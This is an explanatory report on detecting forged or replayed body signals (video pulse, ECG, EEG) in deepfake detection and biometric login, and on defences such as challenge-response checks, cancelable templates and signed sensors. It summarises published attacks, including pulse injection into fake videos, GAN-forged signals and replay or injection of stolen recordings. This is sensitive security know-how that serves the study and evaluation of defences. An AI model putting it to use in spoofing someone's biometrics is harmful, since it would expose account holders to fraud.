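Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) can measure a pulse from video because haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs light. As each heartbeat fills the vessels under the skin, the face reflects slightly less light. The change is too small for people to see, usually less than 1% of the brightness according to *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2025).

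The software finds the face in each frame and averages the colour of the skin, giving three numbers per frame, for red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Averaging thousands of pixels cancels much of the camera's random noise.

Movement and changes in lighting affect these numbers much more than blood does, so the software combines the three colours in a way that cancels most of the interference. CHROM, a common method that de Haan and Jeanne published in 2013, divides each colour by its own average over time and then calculates

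X = 3R − 2G and Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B.

The pulse signal is X − αY, where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If a lamp brightens by 1%, all three colours rise by 1%, and so do X and Y. When lighting causes most of the variation, α is close to 1, so the subtraction removes most of the lighting change. Blood affects green light more than red. A change in green alone moves X and Y in opposite directions, so it remains after the subtraction.

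The software then looks for the strongest rhythm within the range of human heart rates, roughly 0.7 to 4 cycles a second. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles a second, for example, means 72 beats a minute.

### Photographs, masks and recordings

A pulse check can expose a printed photograph, which has no blood flow, or a mask, which covers the wearer's skin. Researchers first published such checks in 2016, according to *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020). The survey rates them as effective against photographs and even high-quality 3D masks, but generally not against replayed video.

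A good recording of a face also captures the colour changes caused by the pulse, so it can pass a pulse check when replayed, whether the attacker shows it to the camera on a screen or feeds it into the system in place of the camera's video. The check may catch a poor recording that has lost those changes.

Masks can also pass in some circumstances. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) used subtle, rhythmic changes in lighting to make pulse software report a false heart rate, and to produce a strong false pulse on a 3D-printed mask. The attack relied on knowledge of the software's neural network, and the researchers tried it on only four people's faces. Still, it showed that software that checks only for a rhythm may be unable to distinguish blood flow from changes in lighting.

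### FakeCatcher and the early hope

Pulse checks seemed a promising way to detect synthesized faces because developers had trained generators to produce faces that looked right, not to reproduce the invisible colour changes caused by a pulse. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) compared the pulse to a special mark on genuine banknotes that forgers don't know how to make.

In a real face, one heart drives the colour changes in both cheeks, so the signals from different places should agree and stay consistent over time. Ciftci and colleagues expected generators to disturb this agreement, but didn't assume that a fake would have no rhythm. Their detector, FakeCatcher, divides the middle of the face into 32 patches and extracts a colour signal from each. It arranges the signals and their frequencies into an image, which a neural network classifies as real or fake.

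FakeCatcher was 96% accurate on an early research collection and 91% accurate on 142 varied videos the researchers had gathered online. But when they trained it on the early collection, whose fakes all came from one generator, its accuracy on the online videos was 68%. Training on fakes from four generators raised this to 85%. On Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity videos, FakeCatcher detected 99% of the fakes but labelled 24% of the real videos as fake.

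Intel later turned FakeCatcher into a product and advertised 96% accuracy and results in milliseconds. The BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* reports that journalists tried it on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It caught all but one of the fakes but labeled several real videos as fake. Blood flow is harder to detect in pixelated video, so a check that requires a pulse can easily reject genuine footage.

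In *DeepFakes Have No Heart*, Boccignone, Bursic and colleagues (2022) detected fakes by measuring the complexity of changes in heart rate. They reported that this simple method worked on fakes from different generators. A year later, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, were more cautious in *On Using rPPG Signals for DeepFake Detection*. Their preliminary tests suggested that heart information might contribute little to detecting fakes in uncompressed video, although heart-rate frequencies did help with compressed video.

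FakeCatcher's results had already given a reason for doubt. In one test, Ciftci and colleagues tried to pick out the real video from pairs of one real and one fake. They were right 88.5% of the time using only frequencies in the normal heart-rate range, and 94.9% of the time using only frequencies above 4.68 cycles a second (281 beats a minute). That higher range contains at most faint overtones of a resting pulse, so much of the useful information probably came from something other than the pulse.

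Ciftci and colleagues kept some of what pulse software normally discards as noise, because it helped reveal fakes. They predicted that someone would eventually train a generator to imitate biological signals, which would make their method obsolete, but face swaps turned out to carry a pulse even without that training.

### Face swaps with an inherited heartbeat

Clemens Seibold and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin found realistic heartbeats in modern deepfakes, according to the institute's *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025). They filmed twelve people who sat in an evenly lit studio and talked, read or did other simple tasks. They also recorded an ECG and a pulse from a skin sensor for some of these people, to check the heart rates estimated from the video against direct measurements.

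The team then made 858 face swaps with its own method and 32 with an open-source tool for live swaps. The driver is the person in the original video, whose face the software replaces.

| Videos | Average error against the measured heart rate | Median correlation with the driver's heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.80 beats a minute | – |
| Swaps by the team's method | 1.85 beats a minute | 0.55 |
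| Swaps by the live tool | 3.24 beats a minute | 0.89 |

In the face swaps, the measured heart rate was close to that of the driver, the person underneath the swapped face. The team subtracted rhythms that also appeared in the background, so flickering lights or camera noise are unlikely to explain the match.

The heart rate of someone sitting still barely changes, so even an average error of less than two beats a minute can obscure its rises and falls and result in a correlation as low as 0.55. Fraunhofer HHI overstated the result when it announced that the heart rates matched exactly.

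The generator redraws the driver's face frame by frame, matching the colour and brightness of each frame so that the new face fits the scene. The driver's pulse slightly changes that colour, so some of the pulse passes into the new face even though the generator doesn't model a heart. Relative to the noise, the pulse in the fakes was about a quarter weaker than in the genuine videos.

Results for older fakes were much less consistent. In one well-known collection, the correlation with the driver's heart rate ranged from −0.23 to 0.91, and some estimated heart rates were implausible. Compression and noise had damaged many of these videos. That may help explain why earlier researchers, who mostly used such collections, concluded that deepfakes had no heartbeat.

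During a live face swap, the impostor is in front of the camera, and software replaces their face with somebody else's. A pulse check would correctly detect a living person but would not detect the swap.

The Fraunhofer team looks at how blood moves across the face instead of measuring one overall pulse. Blood reaches different parts of the face at different moments and with different strength, and a swap may preserve the overall rhythm while disturbing this pattern. The team trained a detector on maps of local blood flow and obtained an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.874. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video, so it would put about one pair in eight in the wrong order. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The researchers describe the result as preliminary and expect attackers to try imitating blood flow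 as well.

How much of the pulse remains also depends on the type of fake. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, September 2026) made fakes from recordings of 81 people whose pulse had been measured by a contact sensor. The average heart-rate error was 3.1 beats a minute for real videos, 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfer, in which software animates one person's face with another person's movements.

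Motion-transfer videos may still have a pulse despite the larger error. Yang and colleagues compared the pulse measured from each video with that of the person whose face it showed, so any pulse inherited from the person supplying the movements would have counted as an error. They did not have that second person's pulse for comparison.

### What detectors learned from animated photographs

Pulse checks should work best on talking-face videos. Software generates these from one still photograph and a voice recording, so there is no video of a real person whose pulse could carry over into the fake.

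The first results were modest. *PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, July 2026) reported an AUC of 0.826 for a detector that used only the pulse signal estimated from talking-face videos. DeepFakesON-Phys, an older pulse-based detector, had scored 0.999 on face swaps but only 0.576 on these videos. Harraq and Aldwairi cautioned that they had not shown that their detector was responding to a heartbeat.

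In November the same two researchers investigated what such detectors do respond to (*Pulse or Provenance?*, 2026). They took the same number of frames from the start of every video so that length couldn't give the fakes away, and they tested on people who did not appear in the training data. They gave a small neural network the simple CHROM colour signal instead of a sophisticated pulse estimate.

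| Signal from the talking-face videos | AUC |
|---|---|
| CHROM signal from the face | 0.998 |
| CHROM signal from the background | 0.998 |
| CHROM signal from the whole frame | 0.999 |
| Face signal with the frames shuffled | 0.521 |
| Face signal, heart-rate frequencies only | 0.943 |
| Face signal, higher frequencies only | 0.992 |
| Pulse estimated from the face by a dedicated network | 0.869 |

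The other rows show that the strong result in the first row did not come from detecting a pulse. The background, which has no blood flow, revealed the fakes just as well as the face. The dedicated network, which should estimate the pulse better than CHROM does, was worse at finding fakes. Shuffling the frames reduced the detector's performance almost to chance, so it relied on how colours changed from one frame to the next.

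Harraq and Aldwairi also added a synthetic pulse to the signals from the fakes. The detector misclassified 2.5% of these fakes as real videos, compared with 2.0% without the added pulse. If it had relied on detecting a heartbeat, it should have made this error often.

To find where the clue came from, Harraq and Aldwairi regenerated 199 real videos, using each video as its own source. When software animated the face from the first frame alone, the detector could often tell the copy from the original, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.93. When software rebuilt every frame from the matching original frame, the AUC was only 0.58. They suggest that animating a still image causes a slight flicker because each new frame has small colour errors that aren't kept consistent with those in the frame before. They haven't examined the generators to confirm this.

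As well as recognising synthesis, the detector had, to a large extent, learned to treat any video from an unfamiliar source as fake. After training on talking-face videos and real celebrity videos from one collection, it labelled 99.1% of the real videos in another collection as fake, but only 1% of real videos gathered in the same way as its training examples.

This would be a serious problem for a bank, because its customers use many kinds of phone, app and internet connection. Detectors that don't rely on a pulse can have the same weakness. One built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, labelled 86% of the same real videos as fake.

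Poor test design can hide such failures. When Harraq and Aldwairi let real test videos appear in the training data, the AUC of one weak detector rose from 0.634 to 0.929. They recommend testing detectors on backgrounds, shuffled frames and real videos from other sources, and keeping the people used for testing out of the training data.

The study's test set had about 100 real videos of only nine people, and all its detectors except DeepFakesON-Phys only resembled published ones, so it doesn't prove that every pulse-based detector ignores the heartbeat. The background was also a much weaker clue for face swaps than for talking faces, since a face swap normally keeps the real background. But a high score is no longer good evidence that a detector has found a pulse, unless its developers have ruled out these other explanations.

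Yang and colleagues built a detector that combined pulse-related features with facial expressions, head position and gaze. It reached an AUC of 0.928 on their face swaps and 0.968 on motion transfer. On face swaps, expressions and movement alone did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.512, while the pulse-related features alone reached 0.893.

However, those features came from inside a neural network trained to estimate a pulse, and they may also reflect flicker or other traces of synthesis. When Yang and colleagues compared the recovered pulse directly with the sensor's recording, their best single measure separated real videos from face swaps with an AUC of only 0.655. The gap between this result and the one from the features isn't conclusive, because a single measure can't capture everything about a pulse. They did not report the background test that could help settle the question.

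### Adding or changing a pulse

Researchers have also added pulses to videos deliberately, mostly for reasons unrelated to fraud. *Warm Bodies* (2021) describes a way to animate blood flow on photographs and avatars to make them look more lifelike. Viewers chose these versions more often than the originals or a cruder form of the effect. *SCAMPS* (2022) describes computer-generated faces whose skin changes colour with an artificial pulse wave. Because developers know the exact pulse in each video, they can use the videos to train and test software that measures heart rates.

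Other work aims to protect privacy, since a video can reveal a person's heart rate without their consent. PulseEdit (2022) slightly changes the colour of the face to hide the pulse or replace it with another. According to *Visual Content Privacy Protection* (2023), PulseEdit was too slow for live video and protected poorly against pulse software that uses deep learning, but a later method was faster and more effective.

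Zhou and colleagues used a generative video model to give a face a chosen heart rate. Across three collections of videos, the rate measured after editing was typically about 10 or 11 beats a minute from the target. In one test with a target of 120 beats a minute, readings from the original videos were 37 to 57 beats away, depending on the software. After editing, readings from all seven programs were on average within 15 beats of the target.

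An error of 10 beats a minute would be poor for a medical device, but a liveness check may need only a believable heart rate. Zhou and colleagues tested their videos on pulse-measuring software, not on liveness checks or deepfake detectors, so it is unclear how often the videos would pass either. Their method also steers the pulse towards a smooth, regular wave and suppresses individual details, so it probably wouldn't help much in impersonating someone to a system that recognises people by the shape of their pulse, or in forging their ECG from a video.

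PulseEdit changes the whole facial region evenly, which a detector that examines local blood flow could flag. The newer method in *Intervention-Based Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) mainly edits skin with a strong pulse signal and leaves hair, eyes and background almost untouched. Imitating the timing of blood flow across the face would be harder, but the Fraunhofer team's proposed defence can't rely on edited pulses always being uniform.

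A system that requires a detectable pulse will also reject some real people if they use privacy tools to hide their heart rate during video calls.

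## Can a system tell a live body signal from a replayed or generated one?

Software can spot many forged heart and brain signals because most forgeries still differ from real signals in ways that are easy to measure. But developers have mostly tested published detectors on forgeries made in advance. This is an easier test than a real attack, in which the attacker could keep changing a forgery until it passed. Replayed recordings are harder to catch because they came from a living body. A system can catch them by giving the person something new to react to, but this takes time and causes more false rejections.

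### Counting missed attacks and false alarms

A forgery detector can err by accepting an attack or by rejecting a genuine user. The international standard for testing such detectors, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a rate for each error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks.

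Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of fake, meaning each method of making one. In the standard's example, two systems face ten types of fake. The first detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, or 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. The standard therefore uses the APCER for the most successful type at a given level of attacker skill and resources. In this example, that is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

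Every signal generator, and every retrained version of it, could count as a new type of attack. ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured on one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that a more skilled tester may get more fakes of the same type accepted as real, which raises the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). An APCER of zero therefore shows only that those testers failed to fool the system with the fakes they used.

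A detector that refused everybody would also have an APCER of zero. For complete systems, which both match people and detect fakes, the 2023 edition added a measure that sums the share of impostor attacks accepted and the false rejection rate. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, but the same sum is useful for injected signals such as Tapal and Bagley's. The classifier that blocked their main attack in the face test but refused 79% of genuine attempts has a total of 79%. Their simplest system also blocked the main attack in the first imagined-movement dataset, but its total there is only 10.8%, so it is much closer to usable.

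### Natural variation between heartbeats

The intervals between a resting heart's beats vary slightly, partly with breathing, so five in a row might last 0.82, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.81 seconds. A forger who repeatedly copied one stolen heartbeat would produce identical intervals. A check for heart-rate variability measures the time between R peaks and rejects an ECG if the intervals vary too little or in an unnatural way.

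In *A novel dictionary attack on ECG authentication system*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this variability as difficult to reproduce artificially. Karimian and colleagues (2020) used it as one of the countermeasures that reduced the success of forged ECGs to zero in simulations on two public databases. This result applies only to the attacks in their paper.

The check should catch crude repetition, but it probably wouldn't stop forgeries that already have natural timing. BioForge takes its rhythm from a real pulse, and a one-minute recording of the victim's heart contains the victim's own variation in timing.

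Variability is also hard to measure during a quick login. At 70 beats a minute, ten seconds contain about twelve beats and eleven intervals. An estimate of variability based on so few intervals is typically off by a fifth or more. A strict check would also tend to refuse people with unusually steady heartbeats, including many who have had a heart transplant or have nerve damage from diabetes.

### Forty-three attacks on brain signals

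Researchers have often written that EEG has "intrinsic liveness" and that a system using it therefore needs no separate check for fakes. Sohankar Esfahani (2021), in *Brain-based Authentication Systems and Brain Liveness Problem*, a doctoral thesis at Arizona State University, found two arguments behind this claim: that EEG comes from too many neurons for anyone to synthesize it, and that nobody can record it from a distance.

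Neither argument is enough, because a forgery only has to be close enough for the software to accept it, and an attacker can submit a saved recording with no brain connected.

The thesis distinguishes whether a signal came from a living person from whether it was recorded just now, but its experiments test only the first. They use public data from 106 people, each of whom made three two-minute recordings while opening and closing a fist. Sohankar Esfahani used only one of the 64 electrodes, to keep the method suitable for cheap headsets. The detectors were trained on the first 90 seconds of each recording and tested on the last 30, so they were never tested on a new person or a recording from another day.

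The thesis includes 43 attacks, but 40 are real recordings with artificial noise added in one of two ways, at one of 20 levels. Two others come from models that predict how a signal will continue, and one comes from a GAN.

Some of the detectors were set up without forgeries. They measured how far a signal was from typical EEG and used a cutoff based only on genuine recordings. Sohankar Esfahani tried 168 combinations of features, measures and cutoffs against eleven of the attacks. Two combinations had an error of zero, and the worst had an error of 61%. These errors are the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, so a detector that accepted every signal would score 50%.

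The thesis presents the zeros as evidence that the method works on unseen attacks, since no attack influenced the cutoffs. But picking the best of 168 combinations after seeing the results does use information about the attacks, whereas a bank would have to choose its combination beforehand.

Other detectors were classifiers trained on both real and forged signals. One of 54 combinations had zero error when its training included examples from every family of attack. In a harder test, the training left out one or two of the three families:

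| Forgeries used in training | Lowest error, 10-second samples | Highest error, 10-second samples | Average error, all sample lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from predictive models | 0.23% | 21.80% | 12.71% |
| Noise added to the waveform | 1.49% | 28.07% | 15.13% |
| Noise added to the frequencies | 8.05% | 25.05% | 20.13% |
| Both kinds of noise | 1.06% | 6.47% | 3.42% |

The best choice of features depended on which forgeries the classifier had trained on. The features that gave an error of 0.23% after training on predictive models gave 28.05% after training on noise in the waveform. Developers who didn't know which forgeries to expect could easily choose the wrong features. The tests also included the family of forgeries that each classifier had trained on, so the error on unfamiliar forgeries alone may have been higher.

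It is also unclear what the most successful detectors had learned. Sohankar Esfahani filtered the recordings to keep only rhythms of 8 to 13 cycles a second, then made the forgeries from the filtered signals. But every result with zero errors came from features that describe much faster changes, roughly 40 to 80 cycles a second. The filter had left almost nothing in that range in the genuine EEG, so noise added afterwards would stand out.

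The detectors may therefore have learned mainly to spot changes made after filtering, much as some pulse detectors had learned to spot flicker instead of a heartbeat. A fairer test would put real and forged signals through the same filter just before the check.

### Detectors that train on forgeries

A common defence is to train the system on forgeries, as iCTGAN does for gait. Garg and Karimian's paper presents both a GAN that forges ECGs and a neural network for analysing the forgeries.

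Zarean, Tajally and colleagues (2025), in *Robust electroencephalogram-based biometric identification against GAN-generated artificial signals*, describe an EEG system with high accuracy against artificial signals generated by a GAN. On public recordings of 109 people doing six tasks, the system had an F1 score of 99.65% with 64 electrodes and 99.55% with nine. The F1 score combines the share of each person's samples that the system finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. These scores show that the system could tell the 109 people apart, but they don't measure how many forgeries it would accept.

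The recordings appear to come from the same public collection as those in the Arizona State thesis. If so, the two main defences for EEG have been tested on largely the same volunteers.

Training a system on one GAN's output prepares it to detect that GAN's signals, but an attacker can build a different GAN. How well attackers can adapt depends partly on what they know about the system. According to Wu and colleagues, an attacker who knows everything about a model can do the most damage, and designers may assume such an attacker to test the worst case. An attacker who can only submit signals and see the results may still be able to train a substitute model and practise attacks on it. Limiting the number of attempts makes this harder.

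The thesis proposes a sensible test for this, in which attacker and defender take turns improving. But it improves the attacks only against simpler checks, which look for similarity to stored signals. The forgeries used against the zero-error detectors were not adjusted to fool them.

Tapal and Bagley came closer to testing an adaptive attacker. After training, their GAN's discriminator had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.60, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They point out that training the discriminator against the generator is meant to push it towards guessing, so the result doesn't prove that the alterations are undetectable. They suggest training a separate detector on finished forgeries and then retraining the generator against it, a second round that published tests of body-signal detectors mostly lack.

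### A limit on every detector

However good its software, a detector can only use differences that exist between real and generated signals. Suppose it sorts ECG recordings by how much the intervals between beats vary. These figures are invented:

| Variation between beats | Real recordings | Generated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% |
| Medium | 60% | 45% |
| High | 30% | 15% |

If the detector rejects the low-variation group, it catches 40% of the generated recordings and wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. If it also rejects the medium group, it catches 85% but wrongly rejects 70%, and the difference falls to 15 points. No rule based on these three groups can produce a difference above 30 points, because only the low group contains a larger share of the generated recordings than of the real ones.

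Those 30 points are the total variation distance between the two kinds of recording. To calculate it, take the groups in which generated recordings are more common and add up the differences. For any detector,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

The true-positive rate is the share of forgeries caught, or 1 − APCER, and the false-positive rate is the BPCER. The APCER and the BPCER must therefore add up to at least 1 minus the distance, which is 70% in this example. A bank that rejected 5% of its customers would miss at least 65% of the forgeries. If a better generator reduced the distance to 2 points, every detector limited to this information would do little better than guessing.

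How much a generated signal differs from a real one depends on what the detector measures. In the thesis, approximate entropy, a measure of how irregular a signal is, averaged 0.46 for real EEG and 0.79 for signals from the GAN, with little overlap. It also averaged 0.46 for signals from one of the predictive models, so it would hardly help detect those, though other measures might.

More data can also increase the distance. If a recording had ten independent pieces, each with a distance of 30 points, the limit for the whole recording could be as high as 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The pieces of a real recording are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. Filtering or averaging cannot increase the distance, and may reduce it by discarding useful information.

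The limit does not mean forgeries are undetectable today, and the thesis suggests that simple ones still differ greatly from real EEG. But detectors depend on differences between real and synthetic signals, which researchers are trying to eliminate for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as producing realistic data to train medical software.

An unaltered replay is identical to the genuine recording it copies. So if stolen recordings are typical of genuine ones, a detector that rejects 3% of genuine signals will also reject about 3% of replays. A system can save earlier submissions and refuse exact copies, but it can't recognise a copy of a recording it has never received. Sohankar Esfahani writes that no method can yet tell the age of a brain signal from the signal alone.

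### Giving the body something new to react to

In a challenge-response check, the system presents a new, unpredictable stimulus and tests whether the body's reaction fits it. A replayed recording contains reactions to an earlier stimulus, so they shouldn't fit the new one.

Suppose a system shows a stream of pictures with ten places where a target could appear, and picks three at random. There are 120 possible arrangements, so one old recording has a 1 in 120 chance of matching. A thief with recordings of 30 different arrangements would have a 1 in 4 chance. With six targets in 30 places, there are 593,775 arrangements, and 30 recordings would be almost useless. In practice, responses overlap and the system has to tolerate small timing errors, so it could distinguish fewer arrangements.

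An attacker who generates the signal has to wait for the challenge and then produce a suitable reaction in time. The brain generally reacts in less than 300 milliseconds, according to Sohankar Esfahani, who took part in an earlier experiment that detected nervousness in people watching horror film scenes. Stress can show up in EEG after about 250 milliseconds but takes three or four seconds to affect the heart, so a challenge based on the heart would give the attacker more time.

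The forger may also have to predict how this particular person reacts to something new, but only if the system checks what is personal about the reaction. A check of timing alone can show that someone reacted just now, but not who it was.

Tapal and Bagley propose a system of this kind for brain signals but have not built it. Each login would show a new sequence of images. The system would first compare the EEG with the person's template, then check that the P300 responses came at the right times for that sequence's targets. To pass, an attacker would have to capture the victim's live response or generate their EEG for a new sequence, which Tapal and Bagley consider an unsolved problem.

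The proposal depends on a template still working when the images change. In support, Tapal and Bagley cite their nearly identical EERs for faces and letters. But the face and letter tests used different people, and each system was enrolled and tested on the same kind of image. The results therefore don't show that a template made from someone's reactions to faces would recognise that person's reactions to letters. Testing that would require recording the same people with both. Tapal and Bagley list the template's stability and the number of challenges needed as open questions.

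The same idea works with other parts of the body. An iris scanner can change the light and check that the pupil responds, an approach Czajka published in 2015 and the thesis reviews. Researchers have also built prototypes that vibrate the hand and measure how its tissue changes the vibration, or that stimulate the forearm with weak electrical pulses and record how the fingers move. In both, the reaction depends on the person's anatomy as well as the challenge, so one measurement could help confirm both the person's identity and their live presence. A fair test of such a system should include a forger who has studied many of the victim's earlier reactions and tries to predict the next one.

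### What the checks cost

Challenge-response adds a second way for genuine users to fail, and someone who blinks or misses a target might well be refused. In Tapal and Bagley's tests, the simplest system refused 23.7% of genuine attempts with faces and 17.1% with letters, although they had set the threshold to refuse about 10%. If a timing check refused 10% of the remaining attempts, the totals would rise to about 31% and 25%.

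It also takes time. A single P300 is small compared with the rest of the EEG, so systems usually average the responses to several targets. Ten targets spaced two seconds apart would take 20 seconds, plus the time to put on a headset. Passive checks can be quicker, but shortening them sometimes reduces accuracy. When Sohankar Esfahani shortened the samples from ten seconds to as little as one, the error rose in about half the cases and fell in about a quarter.

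Comfort and accessibility limit the choice of stimulus. Electrical pulses tingle, rapidly flashing images can be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy, and blind people can't use a visual test. Emotional stimuli are also a problem because the same scene doesn't frighten everyone. Sohankar Esfahani lists such differences between people as a drawback of challenges, along with extra hardware and more effort for the user.

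When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from passive checks can be false. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 logins a day, ten of them attacks, and its detector misses 5% of attacks (its APCER) and rejects 1% of genuine logins (its BPCER). It would catch nine or ten attacks a day and wrongly stop about 1,000 customers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The bank would need another way to let those customers in, and an attacker could try that route too.

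## What do trusted sensors, second factors and replaceable templates add?

Checks for fakes will miss some forgeries, so designers also try to limit the damage from a forgery or leak. They can store templates in a replaceable form, verify that data came from a genuine sensor, or require a second factor besides the body signal.

### Assume that signals will leak

NIST writes that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", because other people can often get them online or without consent. Its examples are faces, fingerprints and irises, but the same is increasingly true of heart signals. Krish and colleagues cite reported leaks of body-signal data from Fitbit and Apple devices, and warn that many products from other makers are less secure. Cameras can also record a person's walk, and sometimes their pulse, without contact.

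Researchers publish recordings on purpose, and all the collections in the BioForge experiments were public. Taking a collection down may not help much. OBF, which has face video, pulse and ECG recordings of the same people, is no longer available because of concerns about European privacy law, but anyone who had already downloaded it may still have a copy.

A customer cannot replace a leaked heartbeat pattern as they would a password. Brain signals offer slightly more choice because they vary with the mental task, and one earlier proposal was to switch users to a new task after a leak. Wang, Wang and Hu (2022) object in *Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* that there are few tasks to choose from, some work much worse than others, and the raw recordings remain unprotected.

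A leaked EEG template can also cause harm unrelated to logging in. Templates can reveal a person's age, gender, drug use and neurological disorders, according to Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on deep networks.

### Replaceable templates

Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is practically impossible to reverse. Changing one character of the password changes the whole hash. Hashing works for passwords because users type exactly the same one each time, but no two recordings of a heart or brain are identical, so a biometric system needs a transformation that is hard to reverse but gives similar results for similar signals.

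A cancelable template is deliberately transformed so that the system can revoke it and reissue it in another form after a leak. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, says such schemes need to prevent anyone from recovering the original signal from the template, linking one person's templates across services, or using an old template after the system has replaced it.

Wang, Wang and Hu built what they describe as the first cancelable template for EEG. Their system measures how closely the rhythms at each pair of 64 electrodes stay in step, then summarises the pattern in 70 numbers. It does this once with the person's eyes open and once with them closed. The transformation has four steps:

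1. A key determines a random reordering of the first list of 70 numbers.
2. The system multiplies each number in the reordered list by the number in the same place in the second list.
3. It combines the products into a smaller set of weighted sums, with weights that also depend on the key.
4. It converts the sums into a string of bits, which it stores as the template.

At login, the system transforms the new EEG with the same key and counts how many bits differ from the template.

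The paper gives a small example with four numbers in each list. One key produces the sums 0.22 and 0.51, and another produces 0.31 and 0.25, so the same brain signals yield two different templates. The original numbers are hard to recover because many sets of numbers would give the same sums. When the researchers tried using both templates and both keys, their answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the real numbers. This was one example solved with one method, so it doesn't show how much an attacker with many leaked templates could recover.

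The transformation made the system less accurate:

| Recording condition | EER without the transformation | EER with the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes open | 5.19% | 11.31% |
| Eyes closed | 11.27% | 15.90% |
| Eyes open and closed, combined | – | 8.58% |
| Real movement | 4.39% | 8.29% |
| Imagined movement | 4.93% | 8.71% |
| Real and imagined movement, combined | – | 5.98% |

Wang and colleagues call the 8.58% error rate equivalent to performance without the transformation, which is generous because the untransformed system did better with eyes-open recordings alone. The figures assume the worst case for the key, that everyone uses the same one, so they measure how well people can be told apart by their brain signals alone. But the enrolment and test samples came from the same one-minute recordings, so the error rates would probably be higher if people were tested on another day.

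To test revocation, the researchers attacked their own system with access to the similarity score and up to 20,000 tries. The attack got into 98 of 109 accounts. They then used new keys to replace the templates for those 98 accounts 200 times each, and resubmitted the old forgeries after each replacement. None of the 19,600 attempts succeeded.

Replacing a template therefore makes existing forgeries useless, at least in this test, but the attacker can start again on the new template. Hiding the score and limiting tries would do more to prevent that.

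### A replaceable network

Two of the same researchers later helped adapt the idea to systems that store a neural network for each user, the kind that Wang and colleagues had fooled every time. During enrolment, the system transforms the user's EEG with a random key and trains a generator to imitate the result. It then trains the user's verification network on the generator's output and deletes the key and the transformation. To revoke the network, the system repeats the process with a new key.

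This version lowered the EER within a session from 4.7–9.9% to 2.1–4.1%. Across sessions, the EER fell from 27–35% to 25–29%, which is still far too high for a login. The generator learns only from the genuine user's EEG, so it probably distorts other people's signals more, making them easier to reject.

Forgeries still fooled the new networks every time until the system replaced those networks. Afterward, the old forgeries never worked for 29 of the 36 users, and they worked 0.2% and 6.4% of the time for two others. Revocation failed for the remaining five, about one user in seven, for whom the old forgeries still worked 74% to 100% of the time. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that variability in those users' EEG may play a part.

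### A key that the user keeps

Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Factor Biometric Verification with ECG*, proposed two cancelable schemes in which the user keeps the key and presents it with a heartbeat. One scheme cuts an average heartbeat into pieces, splits each piece in two at a place set by the key, and combines the two parts by convolution, which multiplies and adds their numbers to make a new list. For example, splitting the piece (1, 2, 3, 1, 2) after the second number and convolving the parts gives (3, 7, 4, 4), while splitting it after the third gives (1, 4, 7, 6). A new key therefore produces a new template from the same heartbeat.

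In tests on 285 people, both schemes had equal error rates of about 1% or less when the system used at least three heartbeats per login. But the researchers chose the enrolment and test heartbeats at random, so the tests didn't measure how changes over months would affect accuracy.

Some of that accuracy may also come from the key. When Chiu and colleagues removed fine detail from the heartbeats, the EER fell. They explain that this smoothed out differences between one person's beats, while each user's random key made up for the lost detail. They do not report a separate test in which the impostor has stolen the victim's key, so it is unclear how well the heartbeat alone would keep that impostor out.

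### What a new template cannot fix

Cancelable templates help after a break-in at the service that stores them, but they do little after a recording leaks from a hospital, a watch or a research collection, unless the thief also needs a key that the user holds. A new template still has to match the owner's heart or brain signals, so it will also match a good recording of them. If the system applies the key itself, as in the EEG schemes, a thief can replay the stolen recording and the system will transform it correctly.

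Replaceable templates are also not widely available. NIST accepts that they can make biometrics revocable in much the same way as passwords, but cites their limited supply as one reason for restricting biometrics.

### Matching on the device

An injection attack works only if the system accepts data that did not come from its sensor. One protection is to do the comparison inside the user's device, as phones do for face unlock. The template stays there too, so an attacker has no central database to steal and has to obtain each device separately. NIST recommends local comparison because attacks on central systems can affect more people.

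However, a thief who has the device can take time over the attack. The attack on EEG networks assumed that the attacker had taken the device and bypassed its limit on tries. Local matching is therefore much safer if the template and matching software are in protected hardware that other software on the device cannot read or control.

### Signed recordings

If a service compares signals centrally, NIST requires it to authenticate the sensor or the user's device before capture and to protect the connection between them. One way to authenticate a sensor is to put a secret cryptographic key in it. The service sends a fresh random number, and the sensor returns the recording with a digital signature that covers both. The service can then reject a heartbeat generated on a laptop, which has no valid signature, and an old recording, which was signed with an earlier number. A related method, attestation,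 provides a signed statement of facts about the device, such as its manufacturer and security features.

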